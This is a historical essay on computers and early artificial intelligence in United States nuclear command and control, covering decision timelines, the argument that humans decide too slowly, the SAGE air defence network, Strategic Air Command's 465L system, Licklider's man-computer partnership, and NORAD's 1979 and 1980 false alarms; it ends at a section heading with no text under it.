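# Early artificial intelligence in United States nuclear command and the argument that humans decide too slowly

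## How American nuclear command works and why time matters

Since the 1950s, American nuclear command and control has faced the question of whether a nuclear war would move too fast for people to make the decisions. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and in that time people would have to detect it, identify it, choose a response and send the order. Computers could do parts of this work in seconds, so the armed forces used them first to track bombers, then to warn of missiles and plan strikes. From the 1980s, they also looked to artificial intelligence.

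Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment that warn a president of an attack, let the president decide whether to use nuclear weapons and carry the order to the forces. Officials call it NC3 when they include communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that NC3 consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which belong to several military services.

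### From detection to the order

The first evidence of a missile attack would probably come from satellites, whose infrared sensors pick up the hot exhaust of a rising rocket. Ground radars detect the warheads some minutes later, and other satellite sensors record the nuclear explosions. The physicist Ashton Carter (1985) described this sequence in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, and it still holds today, with newer equipment. He thought the most important use of the sensors might come after the warheads had landed, because their record could be the president's only clear account of how large the attack had been.

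Officers then have to judge whether the signals mean an attack. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the reports, and the Defense Department wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. The rule guards against false alarms, but it slows the assessment because the radar cannot confirm an attack until the missile comes into view. During the Cold War, the United States also kept warning assessment separate from control of the weapons. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) assessed attacks, while the Strategic Air Command ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, explains the split as a way to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

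If the warning holds up, a series of secure conference calls begins. The early calls are for assessing the data, a missile attack conference then brings in the president and the senior commanders, and the last call is for overseeing the sending of orders. The participants include the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the president's chief military adviser. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these plans or, if time allows, ask US Strategic Command, which now runs the nuclear forces, for another. Presidents prove their identity by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit".

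The Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and transmits it simultaneously by radio, by satellite, and through aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to launch a weapon. Unlike a bomber, a missile cannot be recalled after launch.

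Only the president may order nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says the president needs no agreement from military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule the order. Officers must obey only lawful orders, but the service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. The service derives the president's power from the constitutional role of commander in chief, while the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it mostly to policy tradition, beginning with a National Security Council paper of 1948. The secretary of defense is better understood as an adviser on the call. Carter and Hays both describe a "National Command Authority" made up of the president and the secretary, which might suggest that both must agree, but Hays elsewhere calls the president the sole authority,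 and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental group, states that the order needs no second vote.

### Launch on warning and riding out an attack

The time pressure comes mainly from intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs. They sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows, so the United States must launch them before the enemy's warheads land or risk losing them. Bombers can take off on warning and wait in the air. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and Carter noted that they did not need rapid communications or reliable warning to do their job.

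Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Riding out an attack means waiting until the warheads have landed and then retaliating with whatever survives. The term "launch under attack" has more than one meaning, so readers who find it in an official text have to check which is meant. The Nuclear Threat Initiative uses it for firing ICBMs after Russian missiles have taken off but before they hit, which is the same as launch on warning. Hays uses it for a response that follows the first nuclear explosions, and calls a response that comes before them "launch on tactical warning".

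A Strategic Air Command history from 1968 already called "fire on warning" the best military answer to a possible Soviet submarine strike on the silos (National Security Archive, 2019). Under Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, the option entered the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which was then the American nuclear war plan. It has never been the only option, and the United States deliberately does not disclose which it would choose. Some analysts nonetheless think prompt launch was the most important option in the Cold War and the one the command system was built around. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

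Speed matters not only for protecting the silos but also because an attack could kill the president or cut the links to the forces. The Congressional Research Service considers damage to the command system a greater concern than the loss of weapons. Surviving submarines are of little use if no order can reach them, so riding out an attack requires a command system that survives it. When Carter wrote, the Strategic Air Command had been addressing this problem since 1961 by keeping an aircraft with a general on board in the air at all hours.

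### The minutes available to a president

A president's time to decide would depend on where the missile starts and how long an American launch takes. Carter and the Congressional Research Service both give a flight time of about 30 minutes for a land-based missile from Russia. For a missile from a submarine close to the American coast, Carter gave 10 minutes or less, while the Congressional Research Service suggests about half the land-based missile's time, or 15 minutes.

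Launching the missiles takes up some of the last minutes before an attack arrives. A 1975 RAND Corporation report, as summarised by the National Security Archive, estimated that Minuteman missiles, the American ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives only two minutes for an ICBM launch, but that figure covers the launch process alone. The seven-minute figure is the safer guide, because a nearby explosion may still destroy a missile that has just left its silo.

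| | ICBM from Russia | Missile from a submarine near the coast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact | about 30 minutes | 10 to 15 minutes | Carter; Congressional Research Service |
| Decision to Minuteman at high altitude | about 7 minutes | about 7 minutes | RAND figure in the National Security Archive |
| Last useful moment to decide | about minute 23 | minute 3 to 8 | subtraction |
| Left for the president | under 10 minutes | a few minutes at best, perhaps none | analysts' estimate for the ICBM; inference for the submarine |

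The figure of under 10 minutes is an estimate by analysts that the Congressional Research Service reports but does not adopt. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Bruce Blair, a Princeton specialist and former launch control officer, also put it at 10 minutes at most. If the last useful moment is minute 23, then detection, assessment, finding the president and the briefing must take at least 13 minutes. Nobody outside the government can check closely how much time is left to decide, and a president who is asleep or travelling could have less.

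For the submarine missile, the same 13 minutes of preparation would use up all the available time. A shorter conference might save some of it, but not enough to allow deliberation. In Carter's day, however, the silos were not the most likely target of such a missile. He expected the Soviet ICBMs accurate enough to destroy silos to arrive 10 to 20 minutes after the first submarine warheads exploded. Submarine missiles chiefly threatened Washington, the bomber bases and the president's airborne command post, which needed several minutes to load, taxi and take off. A study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, also identifies an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying case for decision time.

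Both timelines assume a surprise attack and a president who wants to fire the ICBMs before they can be hit. A limited strike, or a war that grew out of fighting in Europe, could leave more time. A president who chose to rely on the submarines could also wait.

### Three jobs for a machine

A machine in this chain can process warning data, support a decision or order a launch. Much of the confusion about "computers in charge of nuclear weapons" comes from not distinguishing these three roles.

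Processing warning data means turning sensor signals into a report of how many missiles are coming, their paths and where they will land. Machines already do this. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe warning systems that raise an alert automatically when a signal passes a preset threshold, after which officers examine it. Decision support means sorting information or recommending options while a person decides. Software at the command centres already lays out options and their consequences, and other programs compose the coded order once a person has chosen. Automated launch would let a machine, once switched on, order nuclear use with no further human decision. Saltini and colleagues state that the American systems they describe do not do this.

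Launch on warning differs from automated launch, though critics have sometimes treated the two as the same. *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in the radical science magazine Science for the People, claimed that the policy would leave the decision to fire entirely to machines, but it also described the usual version of the plan as giving the president a yes-or-no choice. The choice is narrow, and a president might well feel bound to follow the computer, but a human still makes it.

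Current American policy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must make a specified decision before the system can act. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised this for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The word "informing" is harder to apply than "executing", because a program that discards a radar track as noise, or ranks one war plan above another, affects what the president will see even if a person signs off on the result.

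### What artificial intelligence meant

The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They meant programs that could do things people would call intelligent in a human, such as using language or solving problems. An early example was the Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, which proved theorems by searching through possible steps and using rules of thumb to avoid hopeless ones. The computers that the air force was then connecting to its radars mostly did fixed calculations on positions and speeds, very fast. This automation mattered a great deal to nuclear command, but few of its builders would have called it artificial intelligence.

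By the 1980s the leading commercial form of artificial intelligence was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. Its builders interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and wrote down several hundred rules of the form "if the patient has these signs, then suspect this infection". They then added a second program that chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. A hypothetical rule for missile warning is "if a satellite reports a launch and the radar on the expected path finds nothing, then lower confidence in the attack". Users could check which rules the system had applied, which was an advantage over getting only an answer. But the system was of little use in situations its specialists had not foreseen. Today's machine learning systems instead derive patterns from large bodies of data, without rules written by hand.

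Nuclear war was an awkward subject for expert systems, which were built from experts' knowledge. Engineers could find people who knew radars, missiles and war plans, but no one who had managed a nuclear exchange. Carter's 1985 conclusion that "there are no experts on nuclear war" applies directly to expert systems, although he was not writing about them.

### The decision-speed argument

The case for giving machines a larger part in all this has taken many forms, which share a structure. Put as premises and a conclusion, the decision-speed argument runs:

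1. Nuclear missiles can reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and in 10 to 15 minutes from a submarine nearby.
2. Certain decisions must be made within that time, or the country will lose its weapons, its leaders or its chance to stop the attack.
3. Those decisions are too many, or must come too quickly, for people to make them in the time available.
4. Machines can make them in time, and well enough to be trusted with them.
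5. Therefore some of the deciding must be given to machines.

The "certain decisions" differ between proposals. In missile warning, they are about which signals are real. In missile defence, they are about battle management, which means tracking the incoming objects, assigning a weapon to each and checking whether it hit. In retaliation, they may include choosing targets or giving the order to fire. The most extreme version of the third premise is the claim that a nuclear exchange would require billions of decisions in half an hour.

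People cite short missile flight times to support both mild and drastic proposals. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said in 2025 that it would use artificial intelligence "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. He was proposing only faster decision support, whereas an advocate of automated launch would cite the same flight times to argue for automating the launch order itself.

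## SAGE and the Air Force command systems that followed it

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was a network of radars and computers that the US Air Force began operating in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Its computers tracked aircraft and calculated how to intercept them, while officers identified the aircraft and decided which weapons to send. In the late 1950s the Air Force began developing nearly two dozen other command systems, most of them descended from SAGE in some way, according to *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, a doctoral thesis on the history of these systems (Volmar, 2019).

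### Why the Air Force wanted computers

Before SAGE, air defence radar operators telephoned in the positions of aircraft, other people marked them on a large board, and controllers used the board to direct fighter pilots towards their targets. A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour covers ten miles a minute, so a mark three minutes old would be 30 miles out. A large raid made the delay worse, because every extra aircraft meant more calls to take and more marks to draw.

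Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, so the president had far more time than a missile attack would later allow. The controllers were short of time because they had to follow many fast aircraft at once and direct fighters to intercept them. People who said that air defence had become too fast for human beings were talking about this tracking and interception. SAGE had no part in the decision to go to war.

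According to *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's official Air Defense Command history from 1965, critics claimed in late 1950 that the radar network then under construction would stop only 5 to 30 per cent of an attacking force. The Air Force asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to study the problem. The study, Project Charles, reported in August 1951 that no new invention would solve it as simply as radar had in the Second World War, but that high-speed digital computers would have an important place. A second group met in the summer of 1952 and estimated that existing and planned defences would destroy at most 20 per cent of the bombers. It thought a concentrated effort, with the technical breakthroughs it expected, could raise the figure to between 60 and 70 per cent.

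Writers often sum up this reasoning with a phrase quoted in Sankaran (2019), *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*. It describes SAGE's goal as supplementing "the fallible, comparatively slow-reacting mind and hand of man". The phrase's original author is uncertain, and it does not appear in McMullen's history, so it is weak evidence of what the designers themselves thought. The argument from speed is easier to document, since it also appears in an Air Force film that accompanied a talk published by the Computer History Museum (2017).

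The phrase contains two complaints, that people are slow and that they make mistakes. Computers were a good remedy for slowness but a less certain one for mistakes, because an error in the program could affect every track at a centre. McMullen notes that a computer with an incorrect program was ineffective, and that programming was then "a new and rare art".

### From radar echo to interceptor

SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a direction centre that housed the computers and the officers who used them. Long-range radars supplied most of the data, and smaller radars filled the gaps in their coverage. A radar measures an aircraft's distance by timing an echo and its bearing from the direction of the antenna. At the long-range stations, a machine called the AN/FST-2 turned the echoes into digital reports and sent them over telephone lines at 1,300 bits per second. It also handled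 height measurements and the signals by which friendly aircraft identified themselves. Staff at the stations maintained the equipment and helped with the height measurements, but no longer had to read out positions over the telephone.

The computer at the direction centre placed the reports from all the radars on one map and joined them into tracks. A track is a record of where one aircraft has been, how fast it is moving and where it should be next. When a new report arrived close to a track's predicted position, the computer added it to the track and recalculated the aircraft's speed and heading. Operators took over where the program had difficulty, for example to start a track for a new aircraft or sort out two tracks that had crossed.

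Identification needed more judgement. The computer compared each track with the flight plans of known aircraft, and a track that matched a plan was probably friendly. If nothing matched, an officer had to decide whether the aircraft was an enemy or perhaps an airliner off course, and could send a fighter to look. Operators selected symbols on their screens with a hand-held pointer called a light gun. They used it to call up information and assign identification numbers to aircraft, as the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* explains.

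Once officers judged an aircraft hostile, the computer worked out which weapons could reach it and where they would meet it. A weapons director chose which to use. The computer then calculated the interceptor's course and corrected it as the target moved. SAGE could send orders to fighter squadrons and to batteries of Bomarc and Nike anti-aircraft missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense*. Some of these missiles carried nuclear warheads, so the network was part of nuclear command as well as a defence against nuclear attack.

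Press reports could make SAGE sound more automatic than it was. While the Air Force was installing the system, Time's *NORAD* said the computers would automatically calculate the "correct employment of defense weapons". In practice, the calculation produced a recommendation. *IBM SAGE*, Thelen's technical description of the machine, compares it to the control system of an industrial plant, with radars as sensors, weapons as actuators, and a computer between them that presents data "for human decisions". SAGE combined decision support with automatic guidance. People chose the target and the weapon, and the computer did most of the steering.

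Each direction centre had two AN/FSQ-7 computers, which IBM built with vacuum tubes. One ran the air battle while the other stood by to take over. Each machine filled 21,000 square feet and drew about a million watts.

### The Army's objection

The Army did not want SAGE to assign targets to its Nike missiles. Lieutenant General S. R. Mickelsen, who commanded its anti-aircraft forces, argued in December 1955 that an enemy could jam SAGE's radars or cut its communications, leaving his batteries with no good way to divide up the targets. His missiles also had a very short flight time, and crews could switch them to a new target almost instantly, an advantage that central control would waste.

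The Air Force cited the speed of an air battle as a reason for a central computer, while Mickelsen cited it as a reason to let local crews make the decisions. Both positions were reasonable, because a central computer could prevent two batteries from firing at the same bomber or an anti-aircraft crew from shooting at an American fighter, but a local crew could keep fighting if the computer or its telephone lines failed.

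General Earle Partridge, who led the joint air defence command, replied that the Army's plan would create two separate air defence systems. In June 1956 the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, chose a compromise in which SAGE would control all the weapons but send its commands to the batteries through the Army's own computer system, Missile Master. The two systems could not yet exchange data, because Missile Master worked at 750 bits per second and SAGE at 1,300. Engineers needed a converter, a common message format and new software before they could test the connection.

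### Cost, delays and performance

In January 1954, Air Defense Command planned to build 46 direction centres at a total cost of about $1.13 billion. Volmar dates a 46-centre schedule to December 1955, but McMullen's more detailed account shows that the planners had cut the number to 32 by then. The plan kept changing as money ran short and equipment arrived late. The table follows McMullen except for its last row, which comes from Volmar. Each combat centre supervised several direction centres.

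| Date of plan | Centres | Expected completion | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 46 direction | January 1961 | first full plan |
| March 1955 | 32 direction, 8 combat | November 1960 | each computer could cover a larger area |
| December 1955 | 32 direction, 8 combat | March 1962 | slower spending and computer deliveries |
| January 1957 | 32 direction, 8 combat | September 1962 | reluctance to buy computers below specification |
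| November 1957 | 29 direction, 7 combat | September 1963 | construction freeze and slower computer production |
| Actually built | 22 direction, 3 of them with a combat centre | 1963 | cancellations from 1958 onwards |

Volmar's figure of 22 sites comes from the most detailed account of what the Air Force built and what it abandoned. Other sources give 23 or 24.

Software caused one of the longest delays. In June 1956, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which was developing SAGE, admitted that it was nearly a year behind on the master program. The laboratory had too few programmers, and they could not get enough time on the one prototype computer. The first sector, New York, opened in June 1958 instead of July 1957. By the end of that year, SAGE covered the east coast from southern Vermont and New Hampshire to Delaware, and inland as far as Ohio.

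Estimates of the total cost differ. Volmar puts it at about $11 billion and says the programme was costing $2 billion a year by 1962. The Computer History Museum talk gives $8 billion in 1964 dollars. These estimates may not cover the same things, but both are several times the 1954 figure. In 1956 Congress was alarmed to learn that the telephone bill for a complete network might exceed $200 million a year. A bulk discount later reduced that estimate to $148 million.

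The early computers also fell short on capacity, one of the main reasons for building them. McMullen reports that the specification required 400 simultaneous tracks, while the version in production in 1956 could handle 100, though elsewhere he says it could not handle even that many. The remedy was to increase the memory from 8,000 to 65,000 registers, or storage locations, starting with the fifteenth machine. Until then, a mass raid of the kind that had justified SAGE could have overloaded the computer as well as the people. Partridge still wanted SAGE as soon as possible, because he considered even a degraded version a vast improvement on the manual system.

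No enemy ever attacked the network, so its performance in war is unknown. The historian Paul Edwards argued in *The Closed World* (1996) that it would not have worked. He said that it was easy to jam and that the Air Force had fudged its tests under combat conditions. Volmar finds factual errors in Edwards's account but accepts his general criticism. In the online collection *Stories about SAGE*, a former weapons controller who worked at the Duluth centre in the 1970s calls the kill rates reported from exercises a sham. This agrees with Edwards, but it is one person's memory of one site.

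### What missiles did to SAGE

SAGE's centres stood above ground on major air bases, where Soviet missiles could destroy them before any bombers arrived. In November 1958 Air Defense Command proposed putting smaller computers, with transistors instead of vacuum tubes, in underground bunkers called Super Combat Centers. The Air Force suspended the plan a year later, when workers had begun digging at only one site, North Bay in Ontario. It then turned to a cheaper precaution called Back-Up Interceptor Control, which began in 1962 and gave selected radar stations command posts that could take over if missiles destroyed the local SAGE centre. People ran these posts by hand at first and with computers later.

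The most accurate date for the end of SAGE is 1983, although most of its centres had closed by 1970. Volmar lists five closures by 1963, four more in 1966 and 1967, and another eight in 1968 and 1969, and writes that six centres stayed open until 1983. The Duluth controller also recalls being at a working SAGE site as late as 1978. Sankaran's account suggests that the whole network closed soon after 1966. Sankaran quotes testimony from that year in which the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, said that defences against bombers contributed very little without a defence against missiles, and then writes that the SAGE centres were shut down.

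The surviving centres and their backups could still watch for aircraft and direct a much smaller force of interceptors, but they could not stop a missile.

### Volmar's argument about organisational politics

Volmar argues that SAGE, and the wider effort to build nuclear command systems, grew out of a series of decisions in which organisations attached technologies they already had to problems that were often vaguely defined. He thinks it is misleading to begin with a threat and end with a solution, as the usual history of SAGE does. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for example, opens its own account in September 1949, when an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test.

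He takes this idea from the "garbage-can model", which the organisation theorists Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. In this model, problems and solutions arise separately and become linked because they happen to meet at the right moment, not because people identified a problem, compared possible solutions and chose the best. For example, engineers may be looking for a use for a machine when officials are under pressure to act.

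SAGE's computer fits the model well, because it existed before the problem that later histories say it was built to solve. It grew out of Whirlwind, a machine that MIT had been developing with Navy money as part of a simulator for training pilots. By 1949 an outside review had criticised Whirlwind, and its opponents complained that the project had spent about $5 million in five years on a machine that only its builders could see a use for. Air defence gave Whirlwind a new purpose and a new sponsor.

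Volmar also points out that the Air Force never set a clear standard for judging SAGE. Histories usually call it a success because it trained programmers, helped create the American computer industry and led to air traffic control and airline booking systems. Nobody could have promised those benefits in 1950, and none of them shows that SAGE could stop bombers. Many of these histories draw on the work of Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith, who wrote with the support of the MITRE Corporation, which MIT had created to work on SAGE. Volmar thinks that Redmond and Smith acted in good faith but adopted the outlook of the engineers they wrote about.

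McMullen's history was written for the Air Force long before Volmar's thesis, and much of it supports Volmar. Air Defense Command at first preferred a rival system from the University of Michigan, which improved on British equipment and was hoped to be ready by 1955. *The Air Force Goes Digital* (Rozee, 2015), a history paper from Barnard College, describes wide distrust within the service of MIT's expensive and untested digital computer. General Partridge, then in charge of Air Force research and development, ended the contest in May 1953 "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". The lack of stated reasons suggests that the decision may not have rested on an open technical comparison.

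There was also a larger dispute over whether to spend money on air defence at all. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in March 1953 that an air defence that could destroy 25 per cent of the attackers would be highly capable, and that bombers aimed at Soviet airfields were a better investment. Supporters of a stronger defence took their case to newspaper columnists, and *Fortune* magazine accused a group of atomic scientists of promoting air defence because they opposed the hydrogen bomb. McMullen notes that nobody else confirmed *Fortune*'s account of how the group formed.

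The Soviet threat still explains much of the decision to spend heavily on air defence. President Eisenhower's government was divided over air defence until August 1953, when it learned that the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear weapon. Opposition then faded, and in October the National Security Council approved a set of improvements, including automation, that would cost about $20 billion over five years. According to a 1975 study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, there was a feeling at the time that money was no object, and the government quickly approved SAGE and several other expensive projects as a result. Volmar's model is less helpful here, because the decision to spend closely followed a real change in Soviet weapons.

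The argument from speed was also a sound reason for some form of automation, because people with telephones could not have kept up with a mass raid by fast aircraft. But it did not show that MIT's system was better than Michigan's or that the country needed 46 centres. In October 1952 General Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of Air Defense Command, had suggested aiming the more advanced MIT system at ballistic missiles, with Michigan's design handling bombers in the meantime. Speed and fear of attack best explain why the government paid for automation in 1953. Volmar's explanation is more convincing for the choice of system and the decision to keep building it after missiles had become the greater danger.

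His broadest claim is that the argument applies to the entire American effort to build nuclear command systems. This needs more caution, because SAGE alone cannot prove it. Strategic Air Command's system is a useful second case because that command had a different job and a much clearer idea of what it wanted.

### Strategic Air Command's 465L system

By 1956, Strategic Air Command's teletype lines and radio links were reportedly too slow for tracking which bombers and missiles were ready and sending them orders. The Air Force issued a formal requirement for a computer network in February 1958 and numbered the project 465L in April. The finished network was called the Strategic Air Command Control System. The Air Force numbered its large electronic systems this way throughout the period, and SAGE was 416L.

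International Telephone and Telegraph was the main contractor, and IBM supplied the AN/FSQ-31 computers. The network linked the command's headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska with command posts at March in California and Barksdale in Louisiana. By 1965 it also had terminals at 13 base command posts and two alternate command posts at missile sites. Status reports on aircraft, tankers and missiles came in to the command posts, where computers sorted and displayed them, and orders travelled in the other direction. Crews in the missile launch control centres could receive messages through the system but could not reply through it.

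465L got commanders' orders to crews faster and gave commanders more current information about their forces, but it had no part in deciding whether to launch. The speed argument for it was therefore modest. It held that clerks and teletype operators passed messages too slowly, and that a computer could do that work without taking any choice away from the commander.

The estimated cost of 465L rose from $139.7 million to $339.8 million in the year to October 1959, and officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense doubted "the validity of the entire 465L concept". They cut the programme in December 1959, and further cuts a year later left what one account calls "a most austere approach". In July 1961 the Defense Department limited 465L to the period before an enemy strike, after which a separate system with airborne command posts would direct the forces.

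That change removed much of the original purpose, since Strategic Air Command had wanted a network that could survive a nuclear attack. It was also realistic, because a computer centre at a well-known base was an obvious target, as SAGE's direction centres were, and an aircraft in flight was much harder to hit.

Edwards reports that 465L's programs ran to over a million lines, four times the size of SAGE's, and took 1,400 person-years to write. Volmar calls Edwards's short description of the system completely inaccurate, so these figures may not be reliable. The contractor delivered the system in March 1965, and it became operational on 1 January 1968, almost ten years after the Air Force had asked for it. Honeywell machines replaced the original computers in 1975. The missile launch centres did not get two-way messaging until a successor network began operating in 1987.

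The history of 465L partly supports Volmar. Strategic Air Command had identified a real problem and asked for a machine to solve it, the kind of orderly decision he thinks was rare. But the command planned the network around its own needs, and others then had to work out how it would fit into a war in which its computers might not survive the first hour.

### The Partridge task force

By 1961 the separate commands had built or ordered many systems of their own, and the Defense Department was worried about how they would work together. McNamara set up a National Command and Control Task Force to study the question. Its chairman was Partridge, by then retired, who had chosen MIT's design in 1953 and then spent years pressing for SAGE's completion. According to Sankaran, the task force found that American nuclear weapons "had outstripped the ability to command and control them". It recommended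 a more centralised structure with much stronger civilian oversight.

Speed was part of the problem, because missiles left commands little time to consult one another. The task force's solution was mainly organisational. Faster computers in each command would not help a president who received conflicting reports from the commands or could not reach the forces. In 1962 the Defense Department began connecting the separate networks under the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, which 465L joined in 1975.

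Sankaran also credits the task force with proposing the modern form of NORAD, the warning command. NORAD had existed since 1957, so the task force can at most have proposed changes to its role and equipment. NORAD's later warning computers also caused problems.

Volmar argues that each system looked reasonable to the organisation that used it, but the systems did not fit together into a defence against a full nuclear war. He would see the task force's findings as confirmation of this. A group led by one of SAGE's strongest supporters reached a similar conclusion about command and control in 1961.

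### Licklider's case for partnership

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a different relationship between people and computers in his paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He had taken part in Project Charles and worked at Lincoln Laboratory on how to present information to SAGE's operators, and he was not satisfied with the military systems. The Air Force had paid for much of the research behind the paper.

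Licklider used "symbiosis" to mean a close partnership in which people and computers each did what they were good at. People would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would do the routine work needed before a decision, such as finding information, plotting graphs and testing the consequences of an idea. As evidence, he cited a record of his own working hours, in which he spent about 85 per cent of his thinking time getting into a position to think. This informal study covered only him and did not measure anyone making a decision under attack.

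Licklider contrasted this partnership with large control systems in which people mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He called these "semi-automatic" systems, which were meant to be fully automatic but fell short. The description fits SAGE, which had the word in its name. A SAGE operator could correct a track or choose a weapon, but could not ask the computer a new kind of question during a battle, because programmers had fixed its possible answers months before.

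In 1960, most people who wanted a computer's help had to describe their problem to a programmer, wait for a turn on the machine and then study a long printout. Licklider argued that if a commander worked this way, the battle would be over before the planning had properly begun. He wanted a computer that a commander could consult as easily as a colleague, changing the question as the situation changed.

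Licklider addressed urgent military decisions most directly when discussing speech recognition. He wrote that a company president usually has time for briefings and meetings, and can leave the computer to specialists, while a military commander is more likely to face a critical decision at short notice. He thought it was easy to exaggerate the idea of a "ten-minute war", but dangerous to count on having more than ten minutes. Because a commander could hardly be asked to stop and learn to type, Licklider expected the armed forces to need computers that could understand speech and talk back.

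Licklider's proposal accepts that humans decide too slowly, but concludes only that computers should help commanders think faster, with commanders still making the decisions. He did not examine the risk of relying on the computer when time is short. A commander who has ten minutes to decide and depends on it for every fact may have no time to discover that one of the facts is wrong.

Licklider accepted that machines might eventually outdo people in most kinds of thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be unable to do much thinking of military importance on their own until 1980. He proposed partnership for the years in between, which he joked might number 10 or 500.

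In October 1962 Licklider joined the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-term research, where he could fund the research himself. He ran a programme that had begun as research on command and control. The programme used a computer left over from SAGE, the AN/FSQ-32, a transistor machine that IBM had built for the cancelled Super Combat Centers. The machine had gone to the System Development Corporation in California, which wrote SAGE's software. With ARPA's money, the company turned it into a time-sharing system, which let many people use one computer at once and get answers within seconds.

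## False alarms at NORAD and the dispute over launch on warning

In 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado sent other command posts several false reports of Soviet missile attacks. Officers recognised the errors within minutes, but bomber crews had already started their engines during two of the alarms. The alarms became important evidence in the dispute over launch on warning, because a president who followed that policy would have only minutes to find out whether a warning was true.

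NORAD began linking its warning systems into one network in 1972. When the sensors picked up something unusual, officers at the main command posts discussed it in a missile display conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), lists 1,544 routine conferences of this kind in 1979 and another 78 to examine possible threats to North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. There had never been a missile attack conference, which would include the president.

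The four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 had quite different causes.

| Date | Apparent threat | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | one submarine missile off the coast of Oregon | a radar picked up an old rocket body that was falling out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | a mass attack | test data entered NORAD's live warning system |
| 15 March 1980 | a missile that might reach Alaska, Canada or Oregon | Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise |
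| 3 June 1980 | submarine missiles, then ICBMs | a chip failed in NORAD's communications equipment |

### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the warning displays at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska and in the Pentagon's command centre. It came from software for testing NORAD's new 427M computer system. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the pattern was that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos.

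The best record of what followed is a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter that accompanies *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a covering note by White House military aide William Odom. Officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD, and within a minute they noticed that the two did not match. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the warning satellites were working normally and had registered no launches, and the radars had detected no such missiles. The threat assessment conference took less than six minutes to conclude that the attack was not real.

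By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown admitted there had been mistakes and ordered a review of the procedures for launching these aircraft. He also wrote that no bomber with nuclear weapons had been activated and that no American nuclear force had gone to a higher state of alert.

Popular accounts often describe a larger response. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes of a "full alert". The 1981 article in Science for the People describes a low-level alert in which missile crews took their launch keys out of strong boxes and put them in the slots. Brown's memorandum is better evidence, because he wrote it within two weeks and had access to the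 commands' reports. But he wanted to reassure the president, so the missile bases may still have taken some minor precaution.

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, reports that test software had moved into the regular warning display in a way nobody could explain. It therefore calls the usual explanation for the alarm, that somebody loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for one.

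Brown told the president that a new rule on connecting test computers had made a recurrence impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980, a computer at a radar station that was not yet in service classified a simulated target as a real one. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and put a switch in the wrong position. A general was supervising each test, the staff recognised each error at once, and no forces reacted. The new precautions helped staff catch such errors but did not prevent them.

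### The faulty chip of June 1980

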